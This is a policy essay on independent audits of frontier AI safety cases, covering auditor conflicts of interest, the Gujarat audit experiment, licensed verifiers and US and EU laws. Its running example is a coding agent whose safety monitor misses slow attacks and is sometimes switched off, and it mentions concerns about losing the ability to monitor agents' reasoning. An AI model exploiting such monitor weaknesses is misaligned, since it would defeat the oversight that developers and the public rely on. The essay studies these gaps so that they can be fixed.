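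Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to correct its relationships with BAE Systems and QinetiQ. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he says that an organisation that buys in work like theirs must remain an "intelligent customer", able to question what it receives. His principle of independence covers the setting of safety policy, regulation, auditing and enforcement.

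Haddon-Cave also found that audits tended to examine the process behind a safety case and ignore its substance, a fault that independence alone would not have fixed. He recounts that a former railway inspector had similarly testified years earlier, at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor who worked this way could have confirmed that the Nimrod handover took place and that the right people had signed.

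The government accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations. The reforms led to a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, but its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, keeps the name "safety case" instead of Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" and makes operators responsible for the case. That is probably better than Haddon-Cave's proposal that the regulator own it, since the regulator would then have to judge its own work. The manual also acknowledges that safety cases have too often remained repositories of evidence with no coherent argument.

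Ministry of Defence guidance now sets out more layers of sign-off, with separate headings for approval within a project, approval outside it and endorsement by regulators. But its *SMP02. Safety Committee* lists an independent safety auditor among the members of a project's safety committee only "if appointed", so a project can still reach sign-off without one, as it could in 2004.

### Which lessons apply to other audits

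The 2004 handover could have happened the same way outside aviation. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod case with a butcher's food safety plan in which meat could cool at a physically impossible speed. The plan did not cover bought-in products, and mishandling them caused an outbreak of disease. Inspectors had not noticed the plan's deficiencies.

In any audit with a closure step, each signer should therefore list the documents they have read and the versions, which for QinetiQ would have meant writing "none". The developer should also hand over a full list of open and ungraded findings, since a summary can hide them. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning about safety cases that claim all identified hazards have acceptable mitigations but refer the reader to a hazard log where this is less clear, so an auditor should read the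 log itself. The regrading of H73 is also a strong reason to give the auditor the final decision on grades.

Other lessons are specific to an old aircraft. Engineers had to reconstruct decades of design decisions, and their analysis took too little account of wear. The Nimrod's long service record also gave people more confidence than it should have. Thirty years without such a fire shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the annual probability of one across the whole fleet was below about 10 per cent. That calculation assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same, but the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989. By 2004 the relevant record was therefore 15 years long, and the limit was about 18 per cent.

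If a change to an aircraft or an AI model creates a new way for harm to occur, its record of uneventful use needs to start again. The Nimrod's record should have started again when the aircraft began to refuel in flight.

Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house is also less useful for AI. Frontier developers already write their own, and they usually have no separate customer who could send a safety case back, as the ministry could have done with BAE Systems' reports. His advice to involve operators is more useful, because the engineers who work with a coding agent every day may know that its monitor often fails or that colleagues switch it off, even if the people writing the safety case do not.

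## Conflicts of interest and how to reduce them

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports behind it. Its customer was the Ministry of Defence, whose project team wanted the case finished and would not have welcomed an objection. An adviser who hopes to keep a client may ask fewer questions, even if the client offers nothing improper.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when something they want, such as money, access to the next model or the goodwill of friends at the company, depends on what they report. The conflict can lead them to omit a finding, grade it too leniently or close it after a weak repair. Readers will rarely notice, because they can't see what was left out or easily tell a lenient grade from a fair one.

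### Six ties between auditor and developer

In most audit markets, the audited company pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more. Suppose the coding agent's auditor earns $2 million a year, including $600,000 from the developer. The auditor risks losing 30 per cent of its income if it grades the monitor's weakness against slow attacks as critical. It could easily defend grading the weakness as significant instead.

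A contract can fix the fee in advance so that it doesn't depend on the findings, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), imagines an auditor with an unfavourable report asking, "Is my business going to dry up?" If developers choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win clients.

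An auditor who owns shares in the developer has a reason to close findings. If a critical finding is holding up a release that would raise the share price, the auditor gains by accepting the repair. Many experts on frontier AI own such shares, often from an earlier job, and cannot sell them quickly because the company is private. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also warns of assessors whose bonuses depend on an AI company's financial performance.

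An auditor that takes no money still needs access to the models. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of compute-intensive products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra before its release, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received four. An honest auditor in that position can still miss problems for lack of time, and it may get no access at all if it refuses the terms.

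Staff also move between developers and auditors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A former employee may have to criticise old colleagues or a safeguard she helped build, and an auditor who wants a job at the developer has a reason not to annoy its managers. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety in nuclear power and AI, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

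Embedding auditors in the company strengthens these personal ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo says that auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer is more likely to mention a week when the monitor was off to someone she knows, so auditors kept at a distance would miss some findings.

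Finally, auditors may have to judge their own advice, which mostly affects decisions about closing findings. They may also sell the developer other services, which can affect the whole audit. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Accenture's specialists are evaluating Anthropic's safeguards, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. A harsh report could make those tools harder to sell, even if the evaluators never speak to the sales staff. The two companies did not address this potential conflict in their press releases about the evaluation.

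### AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and several evaluation organisations have adopted it. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that it forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods.

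Evaluators answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts. The public knows that SecureBio had four days with Astra because SecureBio said so in its answers, where it also noted that at least 20 business days are often necessary, according to AEF-1. Such disclosure lets readers discount a rushed evaluation, but it did not get SecureBio more time.

The forum is an industry group, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which evaluates OpenAI's models. Evaluators are therefore helping to write the rules for their own work. They know the practical difficulties well, but they have a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify them. Brundage and colleagues, who include Stosz and staff of other evaluators, want a separate body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

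In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues set stricter conditions than disclosure:

- Lead auditors own no shares directly in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team discloses any they own.
- Audit firms do not depend on one client for a material part of their revenue.
- Firms keep audits strictly separate from consulting and similar work.
- People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, wait through a cooling-off period.
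- Standard contract terms make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor.

Conflict-of-interest requirements become stricter at higher assurance levels. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts, AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and more varied sources of revenue, and AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, so that work could not reach AAL-3, however much access the evaluators had.

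Brundage and colleagues leave open how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client. Other fields typically set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and charged them all equally, would need ten clients to meet the 10 per cent limit and seven to meet the 15 per cent one. Even if all six companies that signed the White House accord hired it, each would provide about 17 per cent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could stay below it by also working for other companies. But a revenue limit does not address an auditor's dependence on developers for access. METR could receive no money from OpenAI and still be unable to do much of its work without OpenAI's cooperation.

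They also leave open how to treat shares that an auditor may own through an index fund, or that a recent employee may be unable to sell. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they propose letting recent employees join as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They recognise that a subcontractor could then do all the real work, with the lead auditor leading in name only. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings might help, as this requirement has improved results in financial auditing.

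### Who pays the auditors, and how many there are

METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing developers' money. It did not accept payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. NPR reports that, apart from free computing power, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It can afford this because donors support it. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

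Donations may bias an auditor in the other direction, towards grading findings too high. If donors give because they fear AI, an alarming report may bring in more money than a reassuring one. METR agreed with most of Anthropic's conclusions in its spring 2026 reviews, which suggests it can resist this temptation. Auditors should still disclose their main donors as well as their clients.

METR is now short of people more than money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and some of those specialise in a single field such as biology. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. Few organisations could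 assemble such a team for a developer with thousands of employees.

Qualified auditors are scarce, so banning everyone who owns shares in the developer, recently worked for it or has friends there could exclude the people most likely to find a subtle flaw in a monitor. Replacing them with incompetent auditors who have no conflicts would not improve the audit. It is therefore reasonable to apply the strictest rules to the people who set grades and approve the closure of findings, and to let others with known ties contribute technical work under supervision.

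Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work itself because the work was important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other non-profits planned to use their own money for their first embedded evaluations. Donations can support a few pilots, but they may not last if every frontier developer needs several audits a year.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

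An auditor also depends on the employees who answer its questions, and the developer controls their careers. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".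 He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI disputed these accounts, saying that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's claim that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three published. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and did not describe the breach.

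The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said that OpenAI believed the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both sides' accounts therefore include contact with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether the three disclosed anything they were not allowed to, and nobody has published evidence that would settle it. Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the matter believed the researchers, but those people had no access to the investigation.

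Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

The dismissals may also make other employees less open with auditors. Balesni said former colleagues worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, an engineer who does not know what they did wrong cannot know which answers to an auditor are safe, and may volunteer nothing.

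Developers could reduce this fear without giving up their secrets. The audit contract could list what information named employees may share and protect anyone who keeps to the list. If the developer dismisses one of these employees during the audit or soon afterwards, it could explain its reasons confidentially to the board's safety committee and tell the auditor that it has done so. The committee could then check whether the employee broke a written rule or only embarrassed someone.

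### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of remedies for conflicts of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new audit rules.

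The existing rules had several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so at least some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

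Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. The money came from funds raised for the study.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
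4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their reports matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

They also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants that had kept the old system, to see how honestly auditors reported under it. At these plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new rules, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6 per cent, a fall of roughly 80 per cent.

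About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. If pollution readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which were the most exposed to the regulator's penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of 34 in the second year. The results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so the new rules did not succeed just by attracting more honest firms. They estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average payment rose by only 21,000, so the auditors did not simply become richer.

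Since Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some evidence from outside the random comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also explain why each measure may depend on the others. Unless somebody checked the measurements, a plant could cancel out the effect of a higher fee by secretly paying the auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, checks alone would give only weak incentives, because lenient auditors would attract business. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

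The old system already required plants to change auditors after three years, and this evidently did not keep auditors honest. Rotation may have prevented something worse, but an audit firm that loses one plant to rotation can still use its reputation for leniency to win another.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The closest equivalent in AI to a pollution reading is a finding that someone can test, such as a monitor that misses slow attacks. A second auditor can attack the same version of the monitor and compare the results. But two competent, honest reviewers may disagree about a safety case's reasoning, so paying them to agree would encourage them to copy each other. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. AI developers have less to fear from most audit findings, so more honest reports might change their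 behaviour less.

The problem of underpaid audits also applies to AI safety cases, though auditors may be short of time rather than money. An auditor with 4 days for a 20-day job is in much the same position as one paid 24,000 rupees for work that costs 40,000. It can narrow the work and disclose this, as SecureBio did, or sign for checks it did not make.

### Rating agencies and licensed verifiers

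Fathom proposes that governments license private companies or non-profits, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers against safety standards. The government would set the outcomes, and the verifiers would compete to find the best ways of measuring them. Developers that chose to take part would receive partial protection from some kinds of legal liability. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

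Freedman accepts that verifiers could become dependent on large AI companies. He told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. He wants the government to license verifiers so that they have something to lose by being lenient.

Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks a licence would not be enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-approved credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans. If an analyst refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl argues that the agencies followed their incentives, because a strict agency would have lost business at once, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten its survival.

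The delay weakens the threat of losing a licence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $10 million in future profit, and leniency brings in an extra $1 million a year. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10 per cent a year. If only a disaster can expose a bad audit, the chance may be much lower. Suppose a second auditor then repeats 20 per cent of audits, chosen at random. A verifier that does ten lenient audits in a year has an 89 per cent chance that at least one will be checked (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). Losing the licence becomes a serious threat, provided the second auditor can recognise leniency and the government acts on the second auditor's findings.

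The government might hesitate to withdraw an auditor's licence. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. AI has even fewer qualified auditors, so withdrawing one licence could leave some developers with nobody to audit them. Smaller penalties, such as repaying the fee or losing the right to approve the closure of findings for a year, might be easier to impose.

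Scholl also doubts that customers will demand strict audits. A building's buyer wants it to meet the fire code, but an AI system's buyer may not be the one harmed by a disaster and may see light checking as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. He notes that an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark let the private verifier impose penalties. Fathom's version does not, so a verifier's main sanction is to refuse certification, and doing so could lose it the client.

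Reformers also considered random assignment for rating agencies. Scholl thinks random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's system innovative, because verifiers would gain nothing by developing better methods. The Gujarat bonus may be a partial answer, since auditors there could not compete for plants but could earn more by being accurate. An AI scheme could similarly give more assignments to auditors whose findings are confirmed by repeat checks. This would reward accuracy, though not necessarily new kinds of tests.

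Scholl's comparison fits for-profit verifiers better than METR, which has no fee to lose. But METR can't audit every developer on donations, and a law that required many more audits would attract companies that need clients. His argument is therefore strongest against the version of Fathom's plan in which developers choose and pay the verifier. Fathom is right that somebody has to set standards and exclude bad auditors, and a licensing scheme can do both. State licensing schemes are more likely to repeat the rating agencies' mistake the more they rely on developers to choose their verifiers.

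### Which remedy cuts which tie

No single remedy deals with all six ties.

| Remedy | What it cuts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Direct payment by the developer | Hope of future work, if the developer still chooses the auditor |
| Assigned auditor | The reward for a reputation for leniency | Shares, friendships and dependence on access |
| Rotation | Long relationships with one developer | The wish to attract the next developer |
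| Ban on shares and cooling-off periods | Direct gains from a release, and some career ties | Index funds, friendships and hopes of a later job |
| Ban on consulting for audit clients | Income from other services | Attachment to repairs the auditor suggested during the audit |
| Second audit | No tie, but it makes leniency riskier | Errors and loyalties that both auditors share |

A pooled fund has a precedent in German boiler inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It later became the first TÜV, a name that German inspection bodies still use. Because the association also insured boilers, it had a financial reason to find faults. A fund for AI audits would not have that incentive unless it also paid for damage, so its independence would depend on who ran it. If the largest contributors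 controlled the board, they could still jointly choose lenient auditors.

The fund should therefore assign the auditors as well as pay them. When a developer must accept the auditor it is assigned, auditors can't win future work by pleasing it. With only three or four qualified bodies, a fully random draw might send a team without the right skills, so the fund could draw only from those able to do the particular job. A developer should be able to object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, such as shares in a rival, but not to one with a reputation for strictness.

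Rotation is harder to justify while auditors are scarce. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and the reviewers had to work out what system they were examining. A new team every year would repeat much of that work. Even in finance, American legislators did not require companies to rotate audit firms after Enron, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported the idea. If only the person who approves grades and closures changed every year or two, the team would keep more of its knowledge and still gain someone with fewer personal ties to the developer.

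Under every remedy in the table, auditors still depend on the developer for access. A developer can answer an assigned, well-paid auditor slowly, or give a friendlier one an extra week. Developers should therefore agree to access terms before they know which auditor they will get, and the terms should be the same for every auditor. They should set the minimum number of days, the systems available and the staff the auditor may interview. If such terms had guaranteed 20 business days with Astra, SecureBio would not have had to choose between reducing its work and risking its access.

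A second audit is probably the easiest remedy to introduce now, since it does not require a new fund or law. For the coding agent, a second organisation could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind closed findings, using the same version of the monitor. It should choose the sample itself and receive its fee whether or not it agrees with the first auditor. The two auditors should disclose any shared office, donors or former colleagues, because their agreement is weaker evidence if they are connected.

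## What laws and standards require

As of December 2026, no frontier safety law in the United States requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has passed the first law that will, with audits starting in 2028. The European Commission can already examine general-purpose AI models itself. Under most of the laws and standards below, the developer chooses its auditor.

| Instrument | Who needs an audit | Against what | Who chooses the auditor | What counts as independent |
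|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The Act's duties, including compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer | Neither party has a financial interest in the other; the fee does not depend on the result |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | The developer, if it uses one | Not defined |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Methods that the auditor proposes to a state agency | The developer | Free from the developer's control; the fee does not depend on the result |
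| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the law regulates auditors | – | The developer | No interest likely to impair judgement; no job talks during the audit |
| EU AI Act | No routine audit of general-purpose models, but the Commission may evaluate one | The Act's duties on systemic risk | The Commission | Outside experts must be independent of every AI provider |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The model's systemic risks | The developer | Outside evaluators with suitable skill and security |
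| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No binding standard | The company | No binding definition |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Large developers every year; the largest at least every six months | The developer's framework and, for the largest, whether it controls catastrophic risk well enough | The developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | No financial interest; licensed verifiers must be independent of the AI industry |
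| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that want a certificate | The standard's requirements for a management system | The company | Certifiers must follow rules on impartiality |

Few of them provide for what happens after the auditor reports.

| Instrument | Must the developer answer findings? | Who can order a repair? | Who decides that it is done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nobody under the Act; the attorney general can sue for penalties | No provision |
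| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Nobody; the attorney general can sue for penalties | No provision |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Nobody | No provision |
| EU AI Act | It must give the Commission the information and access it requests | The Commission | The Commission, if it accepts binding commitments |
| EU Code, safety chapter | No separate duty | The Commission, under the AI Act | No provision |
| White House Accord | No binding duty | Nobody | No binding rule |
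| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest must, within 14 days | A court, for breaches of the Act; the Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | The verifier gives an opinion, but may base it on a plan; the Secretary lifts emergency orders |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | The certifier can withhold the certificate | The certifier |

### Illinois requires an audit but no reply

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires an annual audit of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

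Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer writes its own framework and must follow it. If the coding agent's company promises only that a monitor will check its agents' actions, an auditor could find that the company kept the promise even though the monitor misses 30 of 100 slow attacks. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail and could describe the monitor's weakness in that assessment. The Act does not require a safety case or an opinion on whether the developer's safety argument for a model is sound.

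The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must describe the nature of its redactions and explain the reasons for them, as far as confidentiality permits. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and they may request the report, subject to the same redactions.

SB 315 requires an audit but has no provision on closing the audit's findings. The auditor must describe material deviations and may recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to respond or keep the auditor updated, and nobody has to check a repair. The Act does require follow-up on employees' concerns. If an engineer anonymously reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act through the developer's internal channel, the developer must update the engineer every month on its investigation and actions. It must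 also share such reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger penalty is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the Act covers. The attorney general could use an auditor's finding to bring a case, but the Act provides only for a penalty, not an order to repair the fault. A developer that falsely announced it had fixed a deviation might also break the ban on materially misleading statements about its framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it may not apply to a team that honestly believes its repair works when it doesn't.

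The next annual audit might cover that repair, but at the current pace of major releases, the developer could release three more models before then.

The Act's rules on evidence also have gaps. Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but the Act does not expressly mention interviews with staff. Its whistleblower section protects employees who take certain concerns to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority to act. The section does not mention employees who go to the auditor, though other Illinois law may protect some disclosures to auditors. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer might want clearer protection before volunteering to an auditor that someone had switched off the monitor.

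Illinois could fix the largest gap before 2028 by requiring developers to publish a written response to each finding with the redacted report. The 30-day deadline already exists, and developers could still dispute a finding or promise to fix the problem later.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois copied much of its law from these two and added an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that under the older approach, developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer could apparently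 comply by disclosing that none were involved.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how California should carry out SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the report in November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

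Ziosi and colleagues say California's first decisions on how to implement SB 53 will affect how it manages these risks for years. The state has to decide which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports to address first. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They also want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

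The case for collecting evidence early is persuasive, because a legislature that knew how often developers' repairs fail could write a better rule on closing audit findings. But SB 53 mostly gives the state documents and incident reports, and the policy still largely lacks verification through audits. If a company reports that it has repaired its monitor, officials have no test result from anyone outside the company unless the company arranged one.

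The report discloses that some authors have interests in the outcome. Conrad Stosz's employer, Transluce, could gain from greater demand for assessments. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

California passed two more laws in September 2026 that may help with verification. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, the kind of body that Fathom proposed. The bill's text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria and application rules. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers, for example over conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in their reports.

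The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework", and no developer has to hire a designated verifier. The law also omits the liability protection in Fathom's plan, since an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Omitting it is sensible because full protection would give developers less reason to act on the findings, but it also leaves them little to gain from choosing a strict verifier. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on whether developers fixed the problems the verifiers found.

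AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public register by 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. People can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards. Legislators dropped that restriction, so an auditor can approve a weak repair and apply for a job at the developer as soon as the audit ends.

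OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September, the day the governor signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer says OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, so that assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information are consistent. OpenAI also supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Lehane acknowledges that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills and changed its mind after the recent jump in capabilities.

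### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported. A company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise, but the accord is voluntary, so nobody could enforce it in court. The accord also lets companies choose their auditors, as OpenAI's November agreements illustrate.

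The FRONTIER Act would create binding federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July with support from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

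The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two levels of audit. Large developers would need an annual check that they comply with their own frameworks, a requirement worded much like the one in the Illinois law. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It could therefore report that the coding agent's monitor is too weak even if the company had kept every promise in its framework.

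The bill also sets a timetable for findings:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the key findings and the verifier's opinion.

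Of the seven American texts, only this one requires a written resolution. Its weakness is that the verifier's opinion can cover actions the developer only intends to take. For example, the verifier might accept a plan to retrain the monitor on day 21, and the developer could report that favourable opinion on day 30 before starting work. The right entry in a findings register would then be "repair promised".

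Under the bill, an applicant for a licence must explain how it will assess whether developers carry out corrections. If the verifier determines that a developer's account is no longer accurate, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary may also order an assessment to evaluate a correction. But the bill leaves the method of checking corrections to each verifier's plan and to future regulations, and it has no general rule that a finding stays open until somebody has tested the correction.

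Under the bill, a developer that refuses to make a correction would not necessarily break the law. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to answer the verifier or misrepresenting the answer. It also lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules would determine how strong the system is. A court could separately order a developer to comply with its own framework.

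The bill's standard is harder to apply than the timetable. It accepts risk mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can measure how many slow attacks a monitor misses, but weighing the remaining danger against the benefits of faster programming requires a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. A private verifier, paid by the developer, would make that judgement. The verifier could report the risk, but a public official would be better placed to decide whether to accept it.

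The bill would give verifiers a reason to record faults. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This partly answers Scholl's worry that verifiers would gain from leniency. It might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make a good system for grading findings more important. The bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, so they would mainly fear losing their licence.

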